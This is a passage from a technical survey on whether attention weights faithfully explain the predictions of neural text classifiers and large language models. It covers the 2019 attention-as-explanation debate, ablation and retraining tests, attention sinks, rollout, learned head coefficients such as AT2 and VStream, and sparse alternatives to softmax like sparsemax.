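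For example, suppose the last layer would give scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 to the vectors of a three-word text if it received each of them alone. Any weighted average of the vectors then has a score between 1.9 and 2.1, so the predicted probability stays between 0.87 and 0.89 whatever the weights are. If the scores are 6, 0 and 0, equal weights also give a score of 2, but moving all the weight to the second word lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.5. A recurrent network can produce similar scores, as in the first case, by spreading the evidence over all the vectors.

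The positive diabetes cases were an exception. Shuffling the weights often changed those predictions a lot, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in a discharge summary are very strong signs of the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, had two objections to these experiments. The first is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the finished weights separately for each text. They didn't show that v, W and b could be set to produce the replacements. Jain and Wallace accept that such weights might be unlikely under their attention layer.

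The second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same average. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", and either word would be enough for a negative prediction, an explanation that cites only "dull" is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace reply that a model should then highlight both words, though they allow that some people may be satisfied with a sufficient reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a reasonable demand if an explanation is meant to account for how the whole model gets from its inputs to its output.

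Both objections have merit, but if shuffling the attention weights leaves the output unchanged, the prediction still didn't depend on which vector got the largest weight. "The model predicted negative because it attended to *waste*" is then wrong as a description of the attention layer. The experiment can't show that the word itself was unimportant, because the recurrent network may already have copied the information from *waste* into the vectors of its neighbours.

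### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to one again. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4 when the first vector is removed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

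The models classified reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp and questions from Yahoo Answers into five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others had a layer over the words in each sentence and a second layer over the sentences, and for these models the tests covered only the second layer.

Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. For 84–90% of documents, neither removal changed the class predicted by the recurrent models with attention over sentences. This is surprising because these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Part of the reason may be that documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences,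 any one of which is enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed vectors one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises with a vector's attention weight.

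The attention ranking often did better than the random one but usually did worse than the gradient ranking. In all 16 models with an encoder (a network that combines each word with its neighbours before the attention layer), the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In 10 of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of all documents.

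The gradient has an advantage because it reflects what a vector contributes as well as how much weight it gets. Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Alone, they would favour the predicted class over its rival by 0.2, 3 and −1, so the first is nearly neutral and the third supports the rival. The weighted average is 0.8, so the predicted class wins. Removing the sentence with the highest weight raises the average to 1.4, and the class changes only when the second sentence is removed too. The gradients for the three sentences are 0.2, 3 and −1, so ranking by gradient puts the second sentence first. Removing it lowers the average to −0.14 and changes the class immediately.

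The gradient ranking may not be the best possible one, and Serrano and Smith don't treat it as if it were. Finding the smallest set of vectors whose removal changes the class would mean trying every combination. They only need to find a shorter list than the attention ranking gives, since this shows that the attention weights put some unnecessary vectors near the top.

Even the better rankings often gave explanations too long to use. In models with one attention layer over hundreds of words, the predicted class sometimes changed only when nearly all the words had been removed. Far fewer removals were enough when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking words by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their simple encoder.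 The most consistent finding of the dispute is that attention weights explain a classifier better when its vectors still correspond to single words.

### Whether the model needs its attention weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the model with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If it does as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention, and we can't learn much about attention in general by changing the weights. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

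| Data set | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention clearly helped on the two hospital tasks but made almost no difference to the last three. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news data sets from their other tests and kept SST as a borderline case. Some of the earlier evidence against attention therefore came from tasks where attention barely improved performance.

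A model may use attention even when its task doesn't require it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, made the attention weights uniform in two ways. On IMDB, a model trained and tested with uniform weights was only 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the original. When they trained the model normally and made the weights uniform only for the test, accuracy fell by 6.3 points. The second result is more relevant to explaining an existing model.

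Vashishth and colleagues also argued that the results for single texts don't carry over to tasks with two texts. One such task, SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Training with uniform weights cut accuracy on SNLI from 75.7% to about 34%, close to random guessing among three classes. On a translation task, it lowered the quality score from 31.3 to 20.9.

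The architecture of their model explains the SNLI result more simply than the nature of the task does. The second sentence affects the prediction only through the attention weights on the first, so with uniform weights the classifier receives no information about the second sentence and has to guess the label from the first alone. Neely and colleagues used a BiLSTM that passes both sentences to the classifier directly, and its accuracy on SNLI was 80.4% with uniform weights and 80.7% with learned ones. Learned attention weights can thus matter less when the classifier gets the same information another way.

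### Rival weights that a model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other three tests address the objection that Jain and Wallace's weights didn't come from any model. One compares the weights of eight models that differ only in their random seeds, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were similar across seeds on SST but differed greatly for patients without diabetes, so it means little that a search could also find very different weights for those patients.

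Another test trains a whole model to be a rival. For each text, the objective is

change in the output − λ · KL(rival weights ‖ original weights)

The first term keeps the rival's predictions close to the original's, and the second is a regulariser that rewards attention weights that differ from the original's. The rival has to use the same parameters for every text, so it has much less freedom than it would if weights were searched for separately for each text.

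On IMDB, one such rival had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original model, although its attention weights differed from the original ones by an average of 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. On Diabetes, a rival with a difference of 0.409 matched the original F1 of 0.775, but one with a difference of 0.646 had an F1 of only 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they maintain that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerated how easy it is. Pruthi and colleagues, cited by Bastings and Filippova, showed that training can even produce attention weights that hide a model's reliance on an input.

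The last test checks whether the rival weights are as informative as the original ones. It uses a simple network that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network. If those weights are highest for the words that matter to the task, the simple network should do well. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
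|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better in the simple network than the weights it learned for itself, so the original weights aren't arbitrary. The rival weights did much worse on three of the data sets, and on SST and IMDB they did worse than uniform weights.

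On Anemia, the rival weights did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the many positive cases in the data and to the handful of strongly indicative words in each, which a rival can't easily avoid. The rival weights also stayed closer to the original ones there than on the other data sets. The drop on Diabetes is somewhat hard to interpret because the rival used for this test already had a reduced F1 of 0.690. IMDB gives cleaner evidence, because the rival classified reviews as well as the original model did, but the simple network performed poorly with the rival's weights.

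This test shows that ordinary training puts useful information into the attention weights, but not that the BiLSTM relies on the highlighted words. The weights come from a network that has read the whole text, so they can pass on information about context that the simple network lacks. For example, they might give "good" a large weight except after "not". Such weights would help the simple network even if the BiLSTM's own last layer hardly depended on them. The IMDB rival makes nearly the same predictions as the original with very different highlights, which also counts against a strict reading of attention maps. Unless the two models reach those predictions in different ways, at least one of their maps must be a poor guide to the words that decide them.

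### Masking words and retraining

Deleting words from the input tests the whole model, not just the attention layer. But as with setting a neuron to zero, the output may change only because the training data contained no such inputs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, avoided this problem by retraining the model. They masked the 10% of words ranked most important in every text, trained a new model on the masked texts, and compared its performance with that of a model trained on texts with random words masked. If the ranking is faithful, masking its top words should reduce performance more.

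Masking an important word may not reduce a model's performance if other words carry the same information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead, even if the original ranking was right about "great". Madsen and colleagues therefore masked 10% of the words at a time, retrained the model, and recomputed the importance of the remaining words before masking more, so that a faithful measure would pick out "liked" next. They repeated this until every word was masked.

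The score is the extra damage from masking by importance rather than at random, summed over all rounds and given as a percentage of the most damage possible. A score of zero means masking by importance is no better than random masking. The table shows average scores over five random seeds for BiLSTMs of the kind Jain and Wallace used. Integrated gradients is a slower method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

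| Data set | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |

Attention was among the best measures on every data set except SST, including three sets of artificial questions that the table leaves out. Some of its leads, such as the one on Diabetes, are within the margin of error. It was also more concentrated on a few words than the other measures, which makes it easier to read. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the task and the model, and that no measure deserves a general recommendation.

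These results don't necessarily contradict Serrano and Smith's, because the two tests measure different things. Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights inside one trained model, whereas Madsen and colleagues trained new models at every step. Madsen and colleagues' score therefore describes a type of model on a task and can't show whether the attention map for one prediction of one model is right. Masking a word may lower the retrained models' accuracy because the word is useful for the task, even if it didn't decide a particular prediction.

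Masking can also reveal the correct label. Importance scores measure how much each word supports that label, so "bad" may be masked in negative reviews but left in positive ones, where it counts against the label. A model retrained on the masked reviews can then learn that "bad" means a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an importance measure look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

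### The direction of a word's effect

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) described a related problem in a model that compares two sentences. The model produced very similar attention maps for three sentence pairs, although it correctly gave each pair a different label. The maps showed which words the model had matched but not which label those matches led to.

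Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation weights get the direction of an input's effect wrong in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test removes the input with the largest explanation weight, positive or negative. If the weight is positive, the model's confidence in its prediction should fall, and they call a rise a violation. Suppose a model is 80% confident that a review is negative and gives its largest attention weight to "good". If removing "good" raises the confidence to 90%, the word was evidence against the prediction it supposedly explains.

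Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an input, to reduce the effect of strange-looking texts. The table shows the share of violations for raw attention weights and for three ways of combining them with the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. The last column is for questions about pictures, where the inputs are image regions.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Picture questions |
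|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying the attention weights by the sign alone keeps the same top-ranked input and changes only the claimed direction of its effect, yet it removes a third to a half of the violations. Multiplying by the size alone leaves every weight positive but ranks inputs with a stronger effect higher, and these more often support the prediction. Multiplying by both gets the direction right in at least 94% of cases.

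This counts against attention if people take a highlighted word to be the reason a review was classified as negative, because they will be wrong in more than a quarter of these cases. People who conclude only that the word mattered can be right in all of them. The test checks only the top input, so a low rate of violations doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is right. But it does catch errors that other tests miss. Liu and colleagues found that four common measures of faithfulness gave similar scores to explanations with many violations and explanations with few.

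### Whether to use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova think the dispute focused on the wrong subject. Most people who want these explanations are developers trying to find out which words mattered for a prediction, and saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out deletion, are designed to show this. These methods usually follow the whole path from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it, where each vector may already combine information from several words. Attention weights require no extra computation, but a gradient needs only one additional backward pass.

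The argument is strong for recurrent models with long texts, where the evidence that words get mixed together is best, but weaker as a general rule. Bastings and Filippova note that some saliency methods are unreliable, and the retraining results of Madsen and colleagues show no consistent advantage for gradients over attention. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention can be useful for other purposes. They cite a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster, a benefit that doesn't require the highlights to be faithful.

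People still use attention weights as explanations, but whether the weights explain predictions remains an open question in the fields that use them. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study of how people classify medical documents, describes the question as still debated. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides, then checks its own model, which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, by removing the sentences with the highest attention weights and seeing whether the predictions change. This check is most informative when it is repeated with the same number of random sentences and the same number chosen by gradient. Comparison with the random sentences shows whether the attention weights carry any information about the prediction, and comparison with the gradient-chosen sentences shows whether an equally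 short explanation would have been better.

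## Reading attention weights in large language models

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, but even a small language model such as LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so a single text produces 512 attention maps. A position's contribution depends on its weight, but also on the size and direction of its value vector, which words earlier layers have mixed into it, and what later layers do with the result.

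### From weights to contributions

A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the attention head's output, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, five times as much. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector, measured after applying the head's output matrix. They tested this on BERT, an early transformer from Google, where the lengths in one head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

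Earlier researchers noticed that BERT's attention heads put large weights on punctuation and on the separator token between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

Length isn't enough either, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector points along the output o:

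cⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ · o) / ‖o‖²

These contributions sum to one, but some can be negative. Suppose all the value vectors lie along one line, with values of −0.2, 2 and 1.2, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The products are −0.12, 0.6 and 0.12, so the output is 0.6 and the contributions are −0.2, 1 and 0.2. The first token gets most of the attention but slightly reduces the output.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by alignment with the output raised it to 83%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also set the value vectors of highly ranked tokens to zero in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This worsened the models' predictions most when tokens were ranked by contribution and least when they were ranked by attention. However, contributions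 are only shares of one attention layer's output, which later layers may not use or may cancel.

### Tokens that absorb attention

For the first token in a text, attention weights explained only 8% of the variance in contributions. Language models attend heavily to this token almost regardless of what it is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, and others call this pattern an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token is a natural place for them because every later position can attend to it, but it can't attend to any of them, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text.

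Other tokens can also act as sinks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a translation model, the marker at the end of the source sentence typically takes about 83% of the attention to that sentence, and the content words about 12%. People often drop the sink from an attention map and rescale the remaining weights to total 100%. A word with 6% of the attention then appears to have 35%. Rescaling preserves the word's rank among the remaining tokens but exaggerates how much the head uses it.

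Dropping the sink can also hide something the model needs. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that these vectors point somewhat away from those of other tokens, which tend to share a direction. Their explanation is that many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up along this shared direction, and the sink cancels the sum. For example, if the sink has a value of −0.2 along this direction and the other tokens average 1, the head's output is zero when the sink gets 83% of the attention, and −0.2 when it gets all of it.

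Researchers haven't settled what else sinks do. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats the sink as a way of doing nothing and a recent analysis in which it carries information about the whole input. Either way, a large attention weight on the first word is poor evidence that the model is using that word.

### Following attention through the layers

Labelling a vector by the word at its position becomes less accurate with depth. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT. The token at the same position had a median share of 31% after the first layer, 14% after the sixth and 11% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more at about 30% of positions. A learned linear map could still identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's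 vectors, so the label is still meaningful, but it leaves out most of what the vector contains.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, an attempt to correct for the mixing of information from different tokens across layers. The method averages the heads in each layer and assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the position's own previous vector. Multiplying the resulting matrices across layers gives an estimate of each input token's share in each final vector.

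For example, a text might have two tokens, the first of which can attend only to itself. If the second position attends to the first with a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, rollout halves this to 0.4. If the weight in layer 2 is 0.2, rollout halves it to 0.1, and the second position keeps 0.9 of its own vector, 40% of which already comes from the first token. The first token's share of the second position's final vector is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, more than twice its raw weight in the last layer.

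Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared rollout's scores with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with that effect, and rollout had 0.71. But raw attention in the first layer already had 0.69, so much of the gain came from undoing the mixing that later layers add. On DistilBERT, where they compared the scores with gradients, rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

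Rollout does worse on models that generate text, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Suppose the second of two tokens always divides its attention evenly between them. Rollout keeps 75% of the second token's share at each layer, so after 12 layers that token has 3% and the first has 97%, although no head gave either token more weight. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias towards early tokens. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted rollout on a generative model and reported an average precision of 23.1 on questions about text passages, compared with 73.7 for its own method, which perturbs attention and observes the effect on the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout only as a description of how attention could pass information along, not of how the hidden vectors change.

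### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left a classifier's prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that in a transformer, exact alternatives generally exist once the text is long enough. If three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all give an output of 1. If value vectors have d coordinates, keeping the output fixed puts d conditions on the weights, and the requirement that they sum to one adds another. With more than d + 1 tokens, these conditions do not fully determine the weights. BERT's heads have 64 coordinates, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change a head's weights without changing its output.

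To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called what remains effective attention. In the example, all three sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers no longer sum to one, and in general some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different reduction that keeps the weights non-negative and summing to one. In BERT, the large peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers was absent from effective attention, in line with Kobayashi and colleagues' result.

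The proof holds the value vectors fixed and lets the weights vary freely, but a real attention head computes its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vectors therefore matters too. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to replacing weights one text at a time. Still, if other weights would have given the same output, the exact pattern of weights can't be the reason for it, as with the shuffled weights of 2019.

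### Learning which heads to trust

These corrections are attempts to derive a token's importance from the model's formulas. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead measure importance by ablation and learn which heads predict it. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), scores how much each earlier piece of text, or source, influenced a passage that a language model wrote.

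Training starts with 2,000 examples of a prompt and the model's response. For each one, the method makes 32 random ablations. Each ablation removes every source with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to its tokens in all layers, and records the new probability of a sentence in the response. The method also records how much attention each head paid to each source while the model was writing that sentence. A source's score is

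score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention from head h and θₕ is that head's coefficient. The predicted result of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. Training adjusts the coefficients, which all start out equal, until these predictions correlate as well as possible with the measured probabilities on a log-odds scale. After that, explaining a new response takes only its attention weights and the formula.

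Suppose source A gets 0.3 of the attention from one head and 0.1 from another, while source B gets 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the two heads gives A 0.2 and B 0.4. If the heads' learned coefficients are 2 and 0.1, the weighted sums are 0.61 for A and 0.27 for B, so the ranking reverses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied documents. They also used it to trace the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to its intermediate thoughts. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources. They also measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of new random ablations.

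On both measures, AT2 consistently beat gradients and plain averaging, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each response. Training it on a general collection of instructions worked almost as well as training it on examples from the task itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took less than half the time of one run of the model, whereas per-example ablation needs at least 32 runs for similar quality.

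Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, as many as explaining 2,000 responses with 32 ablations each. For fewer responses, direct ablation takes fewer runs. AT2 adds up a fixed score for each sentence, so it cannot describe two sentences that matter only when both are removed. A high coefficient shows only that a head's attention predicts the effects of ablation well, and the head itself may not cause those effects.

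### Images in reasoning models

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images. Its method, VStream, divides an image into regions, typically between 16 and 128, and learns one coefficient per attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. Training takes about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. VStream can show which regions influenced each reasoning step while the model is still reasoning.

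They tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. The table gives the range of the four models' average scores. AttnLRP and TAM are slower methods that use the model's internal computations.

| Method | Rank correlation with ablation | Drop from removing top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
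| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Input gradient | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| TAM | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
| VStream | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Random scores reach a correlation of about 0.3, probably because removing more regions does more damage however they are scored. Average attention is therefore only slightly better than chance on this measure. VStream matches the slower methods with about a hundredth of the computation.

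VStream's coefficients don't transfer as well as AT2's seemed to. When it was trained on one kind of problem and tested on another, the correlation on Qwen3-VL was 0.53–0.65, compared with 0.70–0.74 when training and testing used the same kind. Training on a mixture removed the gap. A more serious weakness is that its predictions got worse about a fifth of the way through chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues had trained it only on examples with correct answers, so its explanations are least reliable for wrong answers, which are what developers most want to understand.

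### Shifting attention to see whether behaviour follows

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tested what happens when a model attends more to particular tokens, which predicting the effect of an ablation doesn't show. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help to carry context forward, so they added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's weight by about seven relative to tokens without it.

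They checked that attention had moved. At positions five tokens back, mean attention to these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (a relative increase of 16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA (24%).

GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 percentage points. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't drive it.

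The experiment gives that conclusion only limited support. They verified the shift only at a distance of five tokens, ran each LLaMA model with just two random seeds, and used no model above 3.2 billion parameters. They report the results as changes in "degradation", but the only percentage they define by that name is the decline of attention with distance, so it isn't clear how directly the figures measure the models' predictions. Pushing every head in the same direction may also disrupt useful heads as much as it helps others. Blocking attention to a source altogether, as AT2 does in training, can clearly change what a model writes.

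A second experiment compared how well models recalled one of four invented names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Dangal and Shakya take this as evidence that the decline of attention doesn't predict recall. But attention had declined less in OPT (82%) than in LLaMA (90%), so the model with better recall also kept more attention, and two models are too few to settle the matter. Recall rose with distance in both models while attention fell, which fits their view better, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

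### Using an attention map

An attention map shows which positions one head in one layer averages over when computing its output at a given position. This can suggest a hypothesis, such as that the head attends to the opening quotation mark. A weight near zero usually means that the head takes little directly from that position, though the same information may arrive through another head or a neighbouring token. Measuring how much a position adds to the layer's output also requires the length and direction of its value vector.

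Any claim that a passage influenced what the model wrote needs calibration against ablation:

1. Choose the sources, such as sentences, and collect responses from the model in question, including wrong ones. Coefficients from another model won't do. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that models agreed only partly on which sentences mattered for yes-or-no questions, with a median score of 0.45, and much less on which words did (0.17).
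2. Remove random sets of sources and record the change in the response's probability. For VStream, 1,000 examples with 32 ablations each gave over 90% of the best performance.
3. Fit one coefficient per head, then test the predictions on new examples. Report the scores for random numbers and plain averaging alongside.
4. Compare methods with the same amount of text removed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method can look better just because its scores are higher on average. They rescale the scores until every method keeps the same expected share.
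5. For a decision that matters, ablate the top passages of that particular response and check that it changes.

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show what the model took from a passage or what the MLP blocks did with it. It also can't trace an output to knowledge stored in the weights, because that knowledge has no position in the input. A model can rely heavily on a sentence and misread it, so anyone who uses these scores as citations still has to read the cited sentence to check that it supports the output.

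## Training attention to be sparser or more faithful

Ordinary training does nothing to make attention maps readable. Softmax gives every available position some weight, and the vectors that attention averages each mix information from many words. Researchers have tried to make the maps more readable by replacing softmax, adding terms to the training objective, and removing most of the attention edges from a trained language model.

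### Softmax as a penalised choice

An attention layer could simply give all the weight to the position with the highest score. But a small change in the scores would then either have no effect or move all the weight at once, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, describe softmax as a regularised version of this choice. The layer picks the non-negative weights a₁, a₂ and so on that sum to one and maximise

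Σ aᵢsᵢ − γ · Ω(a)

The attention weights aᵢ maximise the weighted average score minus γΩ, where Ω penalises concentrating the weight and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The average score alone is highest when the top-scoring position gets all the weight. If Ω is the negative entropy, Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ, the solution is the softmax of the scores divided by γ. If Ω is half the sum of squares, ½ Σ aᵢ², the solution is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. The layer solves this problem afresh for each text. Ω is not part of the training objective, and training changes only the scores.

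Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

aᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5. If only the first two positions keep any weight, then (1.0 − τ) + (0.8 − τ) = 1, so τ is 0.4. The third score is below 0.4, so that position gets no weight, as assumed, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax gives 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 for the same scores.

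The zero weight comes from the shape of the penalty. The slope of a ln a falls to minus infinity as a approaches zero, so giving any position a tiny weight lowers the entropy penalty by more than it reduces the average score. The slope of ½a² at zero is zero, so a position gets weight only if its score is high enough. The table shows how the penalty's strength affects both functions for the same three scores.

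| γ | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.0004 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.49, 0.40, 0.11 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 5 | 0.37, 0.36, 0.27 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.15 |

Raising γ makes attention denser because both versions of Ω favour spreading attention out. A sparsity penalty does the opposite to a network's weights. People usually leave γ at 1, but training can still make attention sparser by making the scores larger.

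Niculae and Blondel's fusedmax adds the penalty λ Σ |aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ|, which encourages neighbouring words to have equal weights. With λ = 0.2, the scores above give weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first two words are grouped as one phrase. Their oscarmax does the same for words that aren't next to each other. These functions lose little accuracy compared with softmax. Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax did about as well as softmax at judging whether one sentence implies another, and Niculae and Blondel report comparable or better results on that task, on translation and on summarisation.

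### Whether zeros make a classifier easier to explain

An attention map that highlights three words is easier to read than one that highlights two hundred, but the highlights may still be wrong. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated some of the 2019 tests with sparsemax. They trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts, then compared the attention weights with two sets of gradients, one measuring the influence of each input word and the other the influence of each hidden vector that the attention layer averages. The table gives Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings.

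| Data and model | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| IMDB, transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 20 Newsgroups, BiLSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups, transformer | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| SST, BiLSTM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SST, transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

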